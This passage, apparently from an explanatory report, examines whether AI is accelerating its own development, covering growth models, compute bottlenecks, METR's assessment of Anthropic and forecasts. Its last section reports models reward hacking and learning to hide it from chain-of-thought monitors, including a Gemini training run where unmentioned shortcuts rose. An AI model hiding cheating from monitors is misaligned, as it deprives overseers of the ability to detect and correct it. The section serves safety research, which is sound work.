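If σ is above 1, the earlier threshold still applies. If σ is exactly 1 and computing has a weight of two-thirds, r has to be above 3, and Ho and Whitfill point out that all their estimates would fall below that threshold. If σ is below 1, growth is explosive only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed human staff would make explosive progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

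One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time. If companies responded by using far more computing per researcher, the two are good substitutes. This method puts σ at 2.58, well above 1.

But experiments have also grown. A company would learn little about today's largest models from a test that was close to the state of the art in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its biggest models. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without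 extra experiments.

The same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. The companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first estimate were correct.

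One reply from those who expect an acceleration is that a bottleneck may limit growth only after a great deal of progress. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers the formula with ρ at −0.2 (a σ of about 0.83). Unlimited AI labour would then make software progress about 30 times faster. With equal weights on computing and labour, the exact ceiling is 0.5^(1/−0.2), or 32. Growth could not be explosive, but a year's progress at the old pace would take about 12 days.

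A commenter on Davidson's post argues that the simple formula is wrong. It implies that either labour or computing should already have become a hard bottleneck in AI research, since the ratio between them has changed by several orders of magnitude, but neither has. Davidson found this persuasive for total computing power but less so for experiments near the frontier.

Forethought also argues that AI could reduce the computation each experiment needs. An algorithm that trains a model with half the computation lets a company run twice as many experiments of a given size. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the company will use the same algorithm to train a more powerful frontier model, so its experiments will be no closer to the frontier than before. More efficient training relieves the bottleneck only if small experiments predict the results of large ones.

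*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports some evidence from the University of Chicago's XLab that, roughly, the algorithmic advances that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and confirm. Ho and Whitfill propose to test how much discovery depends on computing power by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover. A full test would need a training run at the frontier, which few organisations can afford.

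### Steps that resist automation

The standard model assumes that AI does all the research. If people still have to do one step in ten, that step may limit how fast the research goes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also objects that the model treats researchers as interchangeable. The model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

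Tadepalli divides research into many tasks and lets α be the share of them that AI can do. Suppose AI labour on those tasks were unlimited, and the human researchers concentrated on the rest. Compared with what the same people could do without AI, research output could rise by a factor of at most

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for less work on another. At Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating half the tasks allows at most a sixfold increase, and automating 90% allows at most about a 370-fold increase. If no task could make up for another, the limits would be twofold and tenfold.

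Progress can accelerate without AI taking over every task, as long as the share left to people shrinks quickly enough. Tadepalli calls this the capability condition. There is also an efficiency condition, which concerns how much research a given amount of computing can do on the tasks already automated. Improving only one eventually stops being enough. If AI becomes more efficient but can't take on new tasks, the steps people still do limit the pace. The same chips have to cover more and more work if AI takes on new tasks without becoming more efficient.

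Each condition has its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. For capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. For the leading models, this length has doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli combines this trend with assumptions about how long research tasks take, and estimates capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

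Growth accelerates without limit in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Most of the remaining doubt is about efficiency, which is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Published estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ about tenfold. Growth accelerates without limit in none of the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves slowest, and in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest.

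The 49% chance covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking. Tadepalli leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, so the chance is lower if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. METR's tasks come from software and research work with measured completion times, and a model that succeeds half the time may still need a person to find its failures.

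### Data for work that nobody can check

Where no program can check the work, models mostly learn from people, and much of what people know has never been written down. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, told Transformer that this will slow even the automation of AI research, because that research involves skills people learn on the job, such as choosing good experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining what they do. He suspects that a developer would first need months of these recordings, that the first attempt to use them would fail, and that many such delays could add several years to the process.

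Tom Davidson replies that people learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, a tiny fraction of what the self-driving car company Waymo needed. Learning from little data must therefore be possible, and Davidson expects automated researchers to work out how fairly soon. A system that could quickly pick up law, computer games and drug discovery in digital form would probably need few examples from the physical world. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects that "the market economy will find a way."

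The comparison with teenagers shows that better ways of learning are possible, but not how long they would take to invent, and Reed thinks automated researchers would be worse at finding such new approaches. Both sides accept that some results can't be sped up. For example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to learn which medicines slow ageing.

A lack of data in fields where AI can't check its own work seems to be a more serious obstacle to superintelligence than to the acceleration itself. The standard model assumes a fixed stock of chips, so AI could speed up software research without learning to run a chip factory. It would then improve quickly at work it can check, while progress in other fields would be delayed by the lack of data. The two sides mostly disagree about how long that delay would last, with guesses from months to more than 20 years.

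### Choosing what to work on

In many automated loops, people still choose the goal. Chen and colleagues describe this choice as the bottleneck that keeps people involved, and they split it into two problems. One is judging whether a proposed direction will work out, which a better evaluator would help with. The other is deciding what is worth evaluating. For example, a company can compare two ways of cutting training costs by trying both on small models, but it can't use such a trial to decide whether to cut costs or make its models more reliable.

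Some researchers are trying to give AI a usable standard for good taste in research. Vincent Herrmann and Jürgen Schmidhuber, cited by Chen and colleagues, treat a task as interesting if it is likely to lead to further progress in compressing data, which means finding shorter descriptions of it. So far this is a theory, and there is no agreed test of whether a system has such taste.

Self-improvement could also accelerate without AI having taste, because the standard model requires only a quantity A that keeps growing, and people can choose that quantity once. A loop whose only goal is to get more research out of each chip could accelerate for a long time without anyone reconsidering the goal. Human judgment slows the loop only if the work has to wait for it. A committee that takes a week to approve each new direction hardly matters when software doubles in quality once a year. If quality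 doubled every week, the delay would matter a great deal, and the company would have a strong incentive to stop asking the committee.

### Limits from physics and mathematics

Physical limits rule out infinite growth more firmly than any estimate of r. Anbar Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, start from a general test. If a system of capability I improves at the rate a(I), the time it needs to go from its present level I₀ to infinity is

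$$T=\int_{I_0}^{\infty}\frac{dI}{a(I)}$$

Growth is explosive if this time is finite. When a(I) is proportional to a power of I, the time is finite only if the exponent is greater than 1. In the standard model the exponent is 1+λ−β, so λ must again be greater than β, and the time in the example is again 64 months.

They then argue that power supply, cooling, memory and data connections all limit a(I). Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as Landauer's limit. At room temperature, a one-gigawatt data centre can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits per second. If every unit of improvement takes at least some fixed amount of computation, a fixed power supply caps the rate of improvement, so capability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

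The argument assumes that a single number can describe capability and that more resources never directly reduce the rate of improvement by more than a limited amount. The proposed scale also has its own maximum, because it measures how close a model's errors on a fixed set of tests are to the lowest possible. If those minimums are correct, no system could reach infinity on the scale under any laws of physics. The limit has little bearing on superintelligence, because a system could pass the best humans long before reaching it, and today's chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's limit requires.

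*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) considers agents that rewrite their own harness while the model's weights stay fixed. If the agent can reach only a fixed set of changes, and quality has a maximum, its gains must eventually shrink. To avoid this, both the set of reachable changes and the tests that tell good changes from bad ones have to keep growing. The set can grow even with fixed weights, because an agent that builds itself a new tool may then be able to make changes it couldn't make before.

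The most abstract limit comes from the theory of computation. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that an agent cannot leave its computational class by revising itself. This class is the set of all yes-or-no problems that some program could solve with the outside resources available to the agent. The proof uses a single program that simulates the agent and every change it makes, including changes to the part that makes the changes. This program could have solved from the start anything the revised agent can solve. For instance, an agent with no outside help can never learn to determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

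The result covers agents that always give an exact answer and revise themselves only in ways a computer can carry out. It allows them unlimited time and memory. New outside resources, such as a database or a teacher, are treated separately, and even these need not move the agent into a higher class. Zenil's argument is instead about models that lose information by training on their own output.

Accounts of runaway self-improvement assume a leap in ability, but they do not require a machine to solve problems that no computer can solve. Chen and colleagues, citing an earlier version of Lu's paper, therefore go too far when they take the result to rule out that leap. Lu says that the theorem sets no ceiling on practical improvement, and gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table, so that it can quickly answer a growing range of questions without leaving its class.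 With unlimited time and memory, a 1980s home computer would be in the same class as a superintelligence running on digital chips.

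## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Most estimates of r come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026 AI was doing enough of it for companies and outside groups to look for a speed-up directly. Their results range from no significant effect at Google DeepMind to a twelvefold gain estimated by Anthropic's staff. Much of the difference comes from what each group measured, such as how fast models improve, how much code AI writes or how productive people feel.

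### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

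METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

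| Calculation | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings almost as much progress as two years did before. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, but the estimate also depends on the choice of scale. Suppose one model raises the success rate on an easy test from 50% to 80%, and the next raises it on a hard test from 5% to 20%. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which advance was bigger, so anyone who builds an index has to assume how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Different assumptions account for much of the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found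 that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its models now solve nearly every problem in many of the tests.

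The scores of unreleased models that came after Claude Mythos strengthen the case for a lasting change in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone could also fit a single jump with Mythos in April 2026, followed by a return to the old pace.

Readers cannot check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that this information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

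METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). But the companies give it access and let it use their models for free, and METR notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR had little to gain from exaggerating a speed-up, but readers who accept its overall figure are still relying heavily on its judgment.

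### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

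If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore speeds up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the factor is about 1.3.

These factors describe progress in the models. The effect on the researchers' own work could be much larger, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her argument starts from the fact that models improve through both larger training runs and better software. If g is the growth rate of each, the rates add up:

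$$g_{\text{total}}=g_{\text{compute}}+g_{\text{software}}$$

If the total doubles while computing power grows at its old rate, software has to supply the whole increase:

$$\frac{g_{\text{software, new}}}{g_{\text{software, old}}}=2+\frac{g_{\text{compute}}}{g_{\text{software, old}}}$$

The answer is 3 if software and computing power used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if software contributed twice as much. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

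Software progress needs both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and multiply together, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra arrives at about 10 times as much labour, as if each researcher did ten days' work every day.

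In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12 times on average. Cotra finds the agreement with her own estimate striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and small changes to Cotra's inputs change her result a lot. If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast instead of 2, and computing power and software contribute equally, the same steps give a speed-up of 1.8 times for software progress and only about 3 times for labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

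Karthik Tadepalli challenges the assumption that computing power for experiments stayed on its old path. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for testing them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress}\propto L^{0.55}K^{0.45}$$

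L is labour, including AI labour, and K is computing power for research. Suppose the pace of software progress has tripled. If K has grown as expected, labour must have risen more than sevenfold. But if K is three times as high as expected, a threefold rise in labour is enough. That rise alone would have made progress only 1.8 times as fast, so AI labour would explain about 40% of the increase. Tadepalli similarly puts AI's share below half.

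METR's finding about training compute does not settle this, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its main training runs faster. But Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do, and the amount of computing power it used for experiments is not public. The dispute is also partly about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had produced more ideas worth testing, AI indirectly caused those gains too.

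### What Anthropic reports about itself

In June 2026, five months before METR's assessment, Anthropic published its own figures in *When AI builds itself*. Claude's share of newly merged code had risen from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80%. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they could produce about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as without AI.

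In the speed test described earlier, Claude Opus 4 made the code that trains a small model about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Because the test stayed the same, the results are good evidence that Claude has improved at this kind of work and now does it better than skilled people. They don't show that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster, because the possible speedup depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and engineers have already removed most of the waste from the code behind a large training run. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

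Claude has also run a research project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, closing 23% of the gap would mean scoring 64.6. Two people closed 23% in about a week, while a team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

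In these examples, the AI has a clear score to aim for. Anthropic says Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals. It also reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck because the company now produces so much more of it.

### Why code counts and surveys mislead

Anthropic says its eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. An engineer who used to fix a bug in 100 lines and now accepts an 800-line fix from Claude merges eight times as much code without fixing any more bugs. People are also more likely to take on less valuable work when code is easier to produce. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Probably nobody would have spent four years on it, so the time actually saved is less than that.

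The figure may still be informative. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under every standard economic model Kwa tried, eight times as much code implies that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. But this assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is in doubt. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

Surveys can also mislead because programmers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as METR found in a trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI.

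The slowdown result is out of date, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were far weaker than current agents. In February 2026, METR estimated in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that programmers from the first trial were now taking 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR thought the real benefit was probably larger, because many programmers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed some of the work where AI helped most. Fair comparisons will get harder to run as people become less willing to work without AI.

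The gap between how fast people thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is a reason to doubt the fourfold and twelvefold figures. Anthropic itself cites the 2025 trial and says the true gain in March was probably somewhat below fourfold. Even an accurate answer would describe only how fast people do their own work. An experiment that takes an afternoon to prepare instead of two days may still have to wait a week for computing power, and it may then fail.

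In early 2026 Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR reviewed the argument and found the survey evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

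### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy now covers the possibility that AI could speed up its own development. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" with two conditions. Anthropic's progress must have reached, or be about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

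In August Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Brinsa reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true speedup could plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

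METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

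Cotra thinks it already has. That is a reasonable reading of METR's figures, but METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If METR's baseline period was unusually slow, recent progress could be twice as fast as METR's average but less than twice as fast as the policy's baseline.

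For now, AI mostly helps human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The details behind that finding are among the material Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't compare it with the arguments about limited computing power for experiments.

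### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in October 2026 in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*. AI was writing most of its production code, but the company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

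The last figure is compatible with Anthropic's 80%, although the two sound very different. Anthropic counted the lines Claude wrote, while DeepMind counted the changes involving a person. An engineer who tells an agent what to build and corrects its first attempt would add to both counts. The two companies may therefore use AI more similarly than the figures suggest.

The steady index is better evidence against a speed-up, because it measures progress in the models themselves. But progress could also stay steady if research is getting harder and AI's help is making up for it. The two companies' results may also be closer than they look, since one end of METR's range for Anthropic is 1.1, which would be hard to distinguish from no change. Or AI may have helped Anthropic more.

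A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which is much looser than the definition used here and could describe a company whose progress has not sped up. His remark may also reflect a real change since October. For the period it covers, the October finding is better evidence because, unlike his remark, it comes from a measurement.

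### Choosing experiments

If AI can write code and run experiments, humans still have an advantage partly in deciding which experiments to run. Anthropic tested this skill on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had pursued an unhelpful direction. It gave a Claude model the work up to that point and had it propose a next step. A second Claude model, with access to the session's outcome, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal from Anthropic's best model as better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

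Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so the 64% does not mean that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because it compares different models on the same moments.

In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn made a fairer comparison between AI and people. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent carried out everyone's experiments, so the test mostly separates skill at choosing experiments from skill at coding them.

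Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The comparison is demanding because the best attempt could come from a different expert on each task, and few people would be best at all eight.

This result bears on the argument that computing power will limit self-improvement. If a model needs fewer than half as many experiments to reach the same conclusion, a fixed set of chips can support more than twice as much research. Even a company short of computing power could benefit from unlimited AI labour, as long as the AI chose its experiments well. But the advantage can't grow indefinitely, because some questions need at least one experiment that uses a lot of computing power.

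*TasteVal* leaves the choice of goal to people. The experts also lacked the knowledge a researcher builds up over years on one problem inside a laboratory, and human judgment may be most valuable when it draws on that knowledge.

### How forecasters responded

METR's result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz was not surprised, but he notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cotra called the assessment the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She warns that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation. The writer Benjamin Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's data on automation, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

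On 10 November the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors expect that AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, even the most aggressive forecaster among them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main reason is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one laboratory. The forecasts could therefore change quickly if that estimate turns out to be wrong or if other laboratories don't see the same effect.

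Three days later, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained a similar change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. In 2026 it went from solving hard exercises to settling famous open problems, and Patel expects something similar in AI research.

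The comparison is partly valid, since AI research also has results that a computer can measure. But checking a proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, takes little computing power, while testing a new training method at full scale can take one of the world's largest computing clusters. Mathematics is therefore better evidence of how good AI's ideas could become than of how quickly a company could test them.

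The researcher Ege Erdil expects progress to take longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He had argued in a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, that research depends on computing power and data as well as thinking, so automating the thinking alone would not set off an explosion. He also expected many kinds of work to need abilities that are harder to automate than reasoning, such as carrying out a long plan coherently.

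AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then, which weakens the second argument. The first is harder to dismiss because it is compatible with METR's result. The pace of progress can double while AI removes delays in writing code and preparing experiments, then fall again once researchers spend most of their time waiting for results.

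## Why does self-training make a system's reasoning harder to read?

As AI does more of the research that improves it, people have more of its work to check. The easiest way to see how a model reached a result is to read its chain of thought, but training a model on its own answers can make this text hard to follow, or leave it clear but missing important reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a reader can follow the text (legibility) separately from whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer (coverage).

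### How the tie to human language loosens

After pretraining, a model reasons in ordinary language because it learned from text that people wrote. Fine-tuning on human examples and scoring by human raters keep its reasoning close to that language. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer does not keep it there, because an answer earns the same score however the reasoning is written. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) warns that reasoning could drift away from legible English as developers scale up this kind of training. The paper's authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

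GRPO, for example, gives every token of an answer the same advantage. When a solution is right, training makes all of it more likely, including a private abbreviation, a word from another language or a phrase that contributed nothing.

A notation needs only a slight benefit to spread. Suppose that 1% of a model's solutions use some private notation, and that these are 1.1 times as likely to be right as the others. If each round trains the model to imitate only its right solutions, the share s that uses the notation after k rounds follows

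$$\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}=1.1^k\,\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}$$

After 50 rounds, the notation appears in about 54% of solutions. A notation with no benefit can also spread by chance, because in each round the system learns from a finite sample of the previous round's text, as in the bell-curve example. An answer key doesn't prevent either kind of drift.

Many training algorithms penalise a model for moving too far from a reference model, which slows the drift away from readable reasoning. But if the newest model becomes the reference for the next round, the drift can still build up over successive rounds.

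### Text that people cannot follow

The best-documented case is R1-Zero, which mixed languages in its reasoning and made it hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the mixing to the base model's training on multiple languages, especially English and Chinese.

DeepSeek trained R1 on readable solutions and also rewarded it for keeping to one language. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how the project developed, quotes DeepSeek's finding that this reward caused "a slight degradation in the model's performance". DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because people preferred the more readable text. R1 still scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME, so readable reasoning did not prevent further progress.

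*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) asks whether a model could instead reason in any language, including code, and translate for the user at the end. That might avoid the loss, but the translation would also be model output, and users who can't read the original couldn't check the translation against it.

Mixing languages is not necessarily a step towards a private code. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) finds that during GRPO training, a model goes back to reasoning in the language that dominated its pretraining, while its performance in languages with little training text drops sharply. Anyone who knows the dominant language can still read the reasoning.

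Some stronger claims about unreadable reasoning have not held up well. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* compared 14 models and reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, another open model, often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving clear answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment using a different hosting company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 20% to zero. R1 also gave fewer wrong answers (29% instead of 40%), which suggests that the original host had set it up badly. The study's author accepted that the rerun undermined some of the paper's conclusions, but added that unreadable text might still help a model, even if clearer text would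 help it more.

OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case. It learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. A commenter on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, because it repeats a word, and thinks o3's style drifted because nothing in its training rewarded writing like a person.

Developers can also make reasoning less informative by training models to keep it short, which saves money. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, penalised OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B for long reasoning. A judge model scored its text from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage combined. The average score on a set of hard science questions fell modestly, from 3.79 to 3.48, but the training lasted only 200 steps.

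### Whether the text contains the real reasons

A clearly written chain of thought can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. In one common test, researchers add a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model gives that answer only when the hint is present, the hint influenced it, and an accurate chain of thought would mention the hint. According to *TRACE* (2026), which summarises several such tests, reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used in only a minority of cases. In another test, researchers cut the reasoning short or insert errors into it. The answer often stays the same, so the model probably didn't need that text to reach it.

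These tests mostly use simple questions, which a model can often answer without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the tests don't distinguish reasoning a model has to write out from reasoning it only tends to write out.

Training can make a model more likely to leave things out of its written reasoning. Suppose a developer uses a second model to monitor the first model's reasoning, and penalises the first model whenever the monitor flags a plan to cheat. OpenAI found in 2025 that this can produce a model that still cheats but whose reasoning no longer alerts the monitor.

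OpenAI therefore proposed penalising only what a monitor finds in the final output. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can also obscure the model's reasoning, in two ways. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both.

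### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google disclosed that it had accidentally put such pressure on a model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small, and no production model came from it.

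During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, so the hacking itself did not decline. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number that the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had dropped by more than half.

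Google also examined a comparable run from after it had stopped exposing the reasoning to this pressure. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacking. The cause of the increase in shortcuts is less clear, because the quoted passage doesn't include the comparison run's rate of hacking.

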